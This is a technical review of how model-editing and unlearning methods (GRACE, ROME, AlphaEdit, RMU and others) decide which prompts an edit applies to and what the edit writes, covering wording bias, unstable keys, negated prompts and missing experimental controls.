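An edit to one fact needs a selection rule that applies it to the right questions, and it must write a change that leads the model to the right answer. Some editors store an explicit test for whether a question falls within an edit's scope. Others change the weights, so the scope depends on how closely a new question's activation matches the one the editor used as its key.

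### Editors with an explicit scope test

SERAC (Mitchell et al., 2022) stores its edits in a memory outside the model and uses a scope classifier to check each new input against them. GRACE (Hartvigsen et al., 2023) runs this check inside the model. It stores the activation for each edited prompt as a key, paired with a vector. When a new activation is close enough to a key, GRACE writes the paired vector.

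In both systems, an experimenter can change the stored answers without touching the scope test, so it is fairly easy to see which part has failed. *Resolving Lexical Bias in Model Editing* (Rizwan, Rosati and colleagues, 2025) reports that tests like GRACE's often fire on the wrong prompts because activations reflect wording as well as meaning. The activation for "The twin city of Pittsburgh is" can be closer to the one for "The twin city of Portsmouth is" than to the one for "Pittsburgh is a twin city of". No distance threshold can then include the paraphrase and exclude the Portsmouth prompt. If the Portsmouth prompt is 0.6 away and the paraphrase 0.8, a threshold of 0.5 misses the paraphrase, a threshold of 0.9 changes the answer about Portsmouth, and a threshold of 0.7 does both.

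GRACE works around this by storing several paraphrases of each edit as separate keys. It needed 1,682 entries for 300 edits from CounterFact, a dataset of invented facts. When the regions around neighbouring keys overlap, GRACE shrinks them, and this can cause it to lose some edits.

Rizwan and colleagues instead change how the program measures distance. A small two-layer network maps each activation to a new vector, and training adjusts the network using pairs of prompts. With d as the distance between the two new vectors, the loss for each pair is

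- ½ · d² for an edit and its paraphrase
- ½ · max(0, m − d)² for an edit and an unrelated prompt.

This pulls paraphrases together and pushes unrelated prompts apart until they are at least m apart. Each edit has one key and its own threshold, which is the largest distance from the key to any of the edit's training paraphrases plus a margin τ. If a new prompt falls within the threshold of its nearest edit, the program returns that edit's stored answer as a fixed string. The edit therefore always delivers the same content, so any wrong answer on a paraphrase or a neighbouring fact is an error of the selection rule.

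Those errors are harder to avoid on new prompts than on training prompts. Rizwan and colleagues found that unseen paraphrases were typically farther from the edit than the average training paraphrase, while unseen irrelevant prompts were generally closer than the nearest irrelevant prompt in training. With a larger τ, the edit applies to more paraphrases but also to more irrelevant prompts.

CounterFact's near misses usually keep the wording of the edit and change the name, so a rule that only compares names could pass. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) tested embedding models, which are trained to place texts with similar meanings close together. The models separated CounterFact's paraphrases from its near misses almost perfectly, but on a dataset of image captions they struggled when only an attribute or a relation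 changed, such as the colour of an object or who was doing what to whom. A scope test trained on CounterFact could have the same weakness.

### Unstable keys

In ROME and related editors, an edit's scope depends on a single key, k*. The editor computes k* by running the model on short texts that end with the subject's name and averaging the activations at the name's last token. The ROME formula implies that the edit changes the layer's output for a new activation k in proportion to kᵀC⁻¹k*. *Keys to Robust Edits* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) calls this product the whitened similarity. It should be high for every way of referring to the subject and low for everything else.

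They measured this similarity for 100 CounterFact facts in a Llama 2 model, on a scale where the original key scores 1. Adding 512 tokens of unrelated text to the prompt lowered the similarity to between 0.2 and 0.9. Rephrasing the name, for example as "Republic of Slovenia" instead of "Slovenia", generally lowered it to less than 0.4 and sometimes to the level of a random key. If the two keys are about equally long, the rephrased name therefore generally gets less than 40% of the intended change.

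Keys for different subjects can also be too similar. Yan and colleagues searched about 80 million tokens of Wikipedia text and found that the key for Michael Jordan overlapped strongly with the activation at "Kobe" in a sentence about basketball. The key for the BMW Z3 overlapped strongly with an activation at "Toyota Celica". They give these similarities in raw units, so it isn't clear what share of the push the wrong subject would get. On the usual tests, ROME left 96.1% of related facts intact, which suggests that harmful overlap is uncommon among the facts in those tests.

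Writing a longer vector makes the edit work on more paraphrases, but it also changes more unrelated answers. Suppose that changing the answer for a paraphrase takes a push of at least a, and that the answer for an unrelated subject stays the same if the push is at most b. If the written vector has length c, the similarity must be at least a/c for the paraphrase and at most b/c for the unrelated subject. Doubling c halves both limits. The bounds that Yan and colleagues derive have this form.

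Their remedy comes close to replacing the selection rule while keeping the written content. They place an adapter in front of the edited matrix and train it to move the activations for different versions of a name towards k*. The adapter is never given the new answer, and the edit stays the same. The table shows how often ROME's edits succeeded without and with the adapter.

| Change to the prompt | Cases used to train the adapter | New cases |
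|---|---|---|
| Rephrased name | 61.0% → 88.0% | 62.6% → 75.5% |
| Shuffled tokens in the name | 13.0% → 59.9% | 13.7% → 28.7% |
| Long unrelated text added | 89.8% → 91.7% | 89.8% → 91.3% |

ROME failed on 37.4% of the new rephrasings. Better keys removed about a third of those failures, and more than two thirds of the failures on rephrasings used in training. A substantial share of the failures therefore came from the key. The remaining failures could have the same cause, because the adapter may not recognise a name it hasn't seen. The results for shuffled names are harder to interpret, since it isn't clear that an edit about Slovenia should act on a jumbled version of the word.

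However, the adapter changes more than the selection rule. It changes the activation that enters the whole matrix, so the original weights also produce a different output. The main experiments also lack a control adapter that moves the same number of activations towards k* at randomly chosen tokens. Such a control would show how much of the improvement depends on recognising the right names. The real adapter lowered the share of related facts left intact only from 96.1% to 94.6%, so its selection was probably much better than random.

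### Prompts that share wording with an edit

Rizwan and colleagues (2026) tested whether shared wording also spreads the effects of weight edits. They used AlphaEdit, which restricts each weight change so that it does not affect a sample of keys for facts the model should keep. After making 2,000 edits in a row to a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, they asked about the same unrelated facts both by putting a different name into the edit's own sentence and by using words as different from the edit as possible.

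| Result after editing | Same wording as the edit | Different wording |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely next token changed | 56.6% | 49.3% |
| An edited answer was among the top 20 tokens | 2.3% | 2.1% |
| An edited answer was among the top 100 tokens | 14.2% | 7.2% |

Shared wording made the top answer 7.3 percentage points more likely to change and doubled the share of prompts with an edited answer in the top 100, as expected if the selection rule responds partly to wording. But nearly half of the answers changed even without shared wording, so it doesn't explain most of the changes.

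The rows for edited answers suggest that simple misfires are not the main cause. If an edit had acted on the wrong prompt and inserted its content, its new answer should have moved to the top. An edited answer was among the top 20 tokens for only 2.3% of prompts with shared wording, so at most about 1 in 25 of the changed answers could have switched to an edited answer. Most of the other changes look like general damage from 2,000 accumulated edits, although many weak misfires could add up to similar damage.

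The long series of edits also makes the comparison less clear, because a prompt that shares no wording with its own edit may share some with one of the other 1,999. Testing after each edit would avoid this. An experimenter could also run a placebo, making 2,000 changes of the same size that use the same keys but write random vectors. If half of the answers still changed, the disturbance would have little to do with the new facts.

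### Negated prompts

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, tested a different kind of near miss, the negated prompt. One of their examples changes the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. The edited model completes "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English", as intended, but it gives the same answer after "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". Liu and colleagues report that all nine editors they tested collapsed on negated prompts, on all four datasets. The models tended to give the edited answer to both "is" and "is not" prompts, even when the edit itself used the negated sentence.

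Liu and colleagues conclude that the edits link a name to an answer and largely ignore the words between them. This is partly because editing methods in the ROME family take the key from the last token of the name, "Darrieux". These language models process text from left to right, so the activation at that token can't depend on whether "is" or "is not" comes next. The selection rule therefore adds the same amount of the write direction in both cases, and choosing a different key at that token wouldn't change this.

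Still, the edit should act on both prompts, because the new fact is relevant to both. If Darrieux's mother tongue is English, "is not" should be followed by some other language. A scope test that covered the whole prompt could keep the edit from acting after "not", but this would only restore the old model's answer. The old model gave her mother tongue as French, so it could correctly complete the negated sentence with "English", which would now contradict the edit.

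The fault therefore lies mainly in what the edit writes, or in how later layers use it. The editing method searches for a vector that makes "English" follow "is". A vector that only raises the probability of the word "English" meets this goal as well as one that represents English as Darrieux's native language. Optimising the vector on several prompts that need different next words for the same fact would make the word-promoting vector fit less well.

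Liu and colleagues also asked the models whether statements such as "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is English" were true or false. All the editing methods did much worse on these questions than when the answer was the edited word. A push towards "English" does little to make "true" more likely, much as the vectors that Gao and colleagues tested often promoted a letter instead of what the letter stood for. The selection rule may also contribute, because an instruction before the name changes the activation at the name, as added text did in Yan and colleagues' work.

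Unedited facts are a useful baseline for both tests, because a model may also mishandle "not" with facts it learned in training. For instance, it may complete "The capital of France is not" with "Paris". Only the difference in results between edited and unedited facts should be attributed to the editing method.

### Mismatched names and images

In *Where a New Concept Must Enter*, Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2026) taught made-up names for 3D objects to BAGEL, a model that can both describe and draw images. They kept the prompts the same and changed which content went with which name, whereas negation keeps the edit and changes the prompt. In this experiment they steered the model by adding a vector to its activations and left all the weights unchanged, but the same control would work for weight edits.

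The selection rule was explicit. The program acted at the tokens of a made-up name, which it found by exact match. At those tokens, it wrote a shift towards the activation that the model produces when it looks at pictures of the object. If t is the activation for the name and t̄ the average over all names in the group, the edited activation is

t′ = t̄ + ‖t − t̄‖ · a,

where a is a unit vector for the object, computed from its pictures after subtracting the average over all objects. The edit changes the direction in which the name differs from the average name, but not how far it differs.

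For the placebo, each name received the vector of another object in the group. The shifts were almost the same length in the two versions (250.7 and 250.4). A separate image model scored the drawings by choosing the closest match among 24 objects, so guessing would be right 4.2% of the time. The table shows the results for eight objects at layer 3.

| Pairing of names and objects | Drew the right object | Chose the right name from four |
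|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.930 | 0.887 |
| Mismatched | 0.000 | 0.138 |
| No edit | 0.036 | 0.254 |

The mismatched version scored below the unedited model because the names now produced drawings of the wrong objects, but the difference of 0.036 is only about 5 of 128 images. The gap between 0.930 and 0.000 matters more, because it shows that a shift of this length at these tokens is not enough by itself to make the model draw the right object.

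Both versions use the same names and the same set of object vectors, so the placebo tests only how they are paired. To test the selection rule by itself, the experimenter would have to write the right vector at other tokens, such as "photo", and see whether the object still appeared. A test of the content by itself would need a vector that doesn't represent any object. The mismatched vectors do represent objects, and the score is zero partly because those vectors worked. Scoring each drawing against the object whose vector the program wrote would show how well they worked.

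Qiu and colleagues changed the content separately in another test, using two other models. Shifting a name towards an object's pictures had no useful effect at any layer in these models. They then kept the same tokens, layer and program, but shifted the name towards the activation of a real word, such as "elephant". The table shows how often the models drew the intended object.

| Model | No edit | Shift towards pictures | Shift towards a real word |
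|---|---|---|---|
| Lumina-DiMOO | 0.104 | 0.010 | 0.656 |
| Omni-Diffusion | 0.250 | 0.000 | 0.500 |

The same selection rule worked with a different vector, so the rule evidently did not cause the failure. Qiu and colleagues attribute it to how these models encode images, which serves to reconstruct an image more than to represent what it shows.

When they also shuffled the names while training BAGEL's weights to draw the objects, the drawing score fell from 0.758 to 0.016, so a mismatched pairing also works as a control for changed weights. For factual edits, one could swap the vectors that two ROME edits write while keeping their keys. If the key only selects and the vector only supplies the answer, a question about Darrieux should produce the answer meant for the other person.

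### Random neurons as a control

Hakimi, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models*, tried to stop models from reciting text they had memorised in training. Their method selects a few neurons in the feed-forward blocks and changes only their output vectors, which alters what each neuron writes but not its selection rule.

The method was tested on 634 memorised passages in OLMo-7B, with about five changes per passage. A passage counted as recoverable if any of 21 attempts closely reproduced it. Side effects were measured by counting how many of the model's correct predictions of the suppressed tokens in other contexts became wrong.

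| Change | Passages still recoverable | Correct predictions lost |
|---|---|---|
| New output vectors | 24.5% | 19.3% |
| Same neurons switched off | 71.9% | 4.7% |
| New output vectors in random neurons | 100.0% | 0.06% |

The random neurons came from the same layers and received the same number of changes, but the changes differed in size. The method is meant to reverse a neuron's contribution to the unwanted token and make it 20 times as large, so the requested change is 19 to 21 times the neuron's existing effect on that token. The selected neurons all had the unwanted token among the 50 tokens they promoted or suppressed most. A random neuron usually has little effect on the token, so it gets a small change, and it may also be barely active on the passage. The very small number of lost predictions also suggests that this control had very little effect.

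Matching the strength of two edits by counting their changes can be misleading. Hakimi and colleagues also applied 100 edits in a row without restoring the weights. Their method moved the weights about four times as far as a rival method, REVS (13.78 against 3.27), even though REVS makes about 75 times as many changes per passage. A better control would choose random neurons and enlarge their changes until the total push on the passage matched that of the real edit.

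Switching off the selected neurons is a more useful comparison because it keeps the same neurons. Changing what they wrote lowered the share of recoverable passages from 71.9% to 24.5%. The two interventions still differ in strength, since switching a neuron off removes its contribution to the unwanted token, while the edit can reverse it. If the edit achieves a share s of the requested change, a contribution that promoted the token is multiplied by 1 − 21s. At s = 0.2, the neuron suppresses the token 3.2 times as strongly as it used to promote it.

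The written vector also affected which other inputs the edit damaged. Giving the neurons new output vectors ruined four times as many correct predictions of the suppressed tokens as switching the neurons off, but it changed the output on random text less than a third as much, as measured by KL divergence. Both edits changed the same neurons, so the difference came from what the neurons wrote.

The 19.3% loss also reveals a weakness in the selection rule. The selected neurons are active in many contexts that require the same token, and the edit affects all of them. General benchmarks wouldn't have shown this, since scores on three of them changed by less than 0.4 points.

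### Unlearning towards a random vector

Unlearning methods try to remove a whole area of knowledge. RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), which Li and colleagues introduced in 2024 with WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, is an extreme case for the distinction between rule and direction because its write direction is random by design. The developer selects some text to forget and some to keep, then trains the model to minimise

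E‖h′(x) − c·r‖² on text to forget + λ · E‖h′(x) − h(x)‖² on text to keep.

Here h is the original model's activation at a chosen layer, h′ is the activation during training, r is a fixed random vector of length one, c sets the length of the target, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. The first term pushes activations on hazardous text towards the random target, and the second keeps activations on other text close to their original values.

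The write direction r contains nothing about biology, hacking or refusal. It is in effect a control with no relevant content, so it can't explain why the model loses hazardous knowledge and keeps the rest. The selectivity must come from the rule learned during training, which determines which text the changed weights redirect.

The content of the change is only partly random, however, because a fully successful edit adds c·r − h(x) on an input x, which also erases the original activation. That erasure may cause most of the damage, in which case the choice of target would hardly matter. Retraining with a different random vector would test this. The new vector should have entries of both signs, because Li and colleagues draw the entries of r between 0 and 1, and any two vectors drawn that way have a cosine of about 0.75.

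Training again would also produce a new selection rule. To keep the old one, the experimenter could record how far the trained model moves each activation towards c·r, then move the original model's activations equally far towards a different vector. If the model still lost hazardous knowledge and kept the rest, this would be direct evidence that the selectivity came from the learned rule.

The training goal doesn't specify what the rule should detect. If the text to forget comes from specialist papers and the text to keep comes from general articles, a rule that responds to technical vocabulary would do well on both. Just as keys can react to shared wording, such a rule could damage answers to harmless biology questions, which are the most important near misses here.

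The training goal also doesn't require the knowledge to disappear from the weights. If the model only redirects its activations, later changes could restore the knowledge. Hakimi and colleagues similarly note that although their own method reduced recitation, they didn't establish that the underlying information was gone.

### Comparisons that editing studies leave out

These experiments fill only some cells of the factorial design. The table shows what each comparison changed and which control would complete it.

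| Comparison | What changed | What stayed the same | Missing control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues, adapter | Keys | The edit | Equally many keys moved at random tokens |
| Rizwan and colleagues (2026), wording | Test prompts | The edits | Equally large edits that write random vectors |
| Qiu and colleagues, mismatched pairs | Which name got which vector | Names, vectors and dose | The right vectors at the wrong tokens |
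| Hakimi and colleagues, random neurons | Neurons and dose | Number of changes | Random neurons at an equal dose |
| Hakimi and colleagues, neurons switched off | What the neurons write | Neurons | A random change of equal length |

These studies most often lack a dose-matched selection rule. Comparing complete editors does not supply one, as Hakimi and colleagues acknowledge about their own comparison with REVS. They suggest swapping components between the two methods.

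None of the comparisons in the table includes an always-on version of the edit either. Hakimi and colleagues tested ordinary steering at every step, which left 28.4% of passages recoverable and disturbed random text about 160 times as much as their edit. But the steering used a different vector, so the extra disturbance can't be attributed to the missing selection rule alone.

An always-on version of a factual edit is easy to build. The experimenter adds the vector that the edit writes for Darrieux at the last token of every person's name. If the model then gives English as everyone's mother tongue, the vector works for anyone, so the key made the edit selective. If the answer changes only for Darrieux and a few similar people, the selectivity comes at least partly from the vector or the model's response to it. Oskin's swaps within ROME come closest to this test, but they don't include an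 always-on version.
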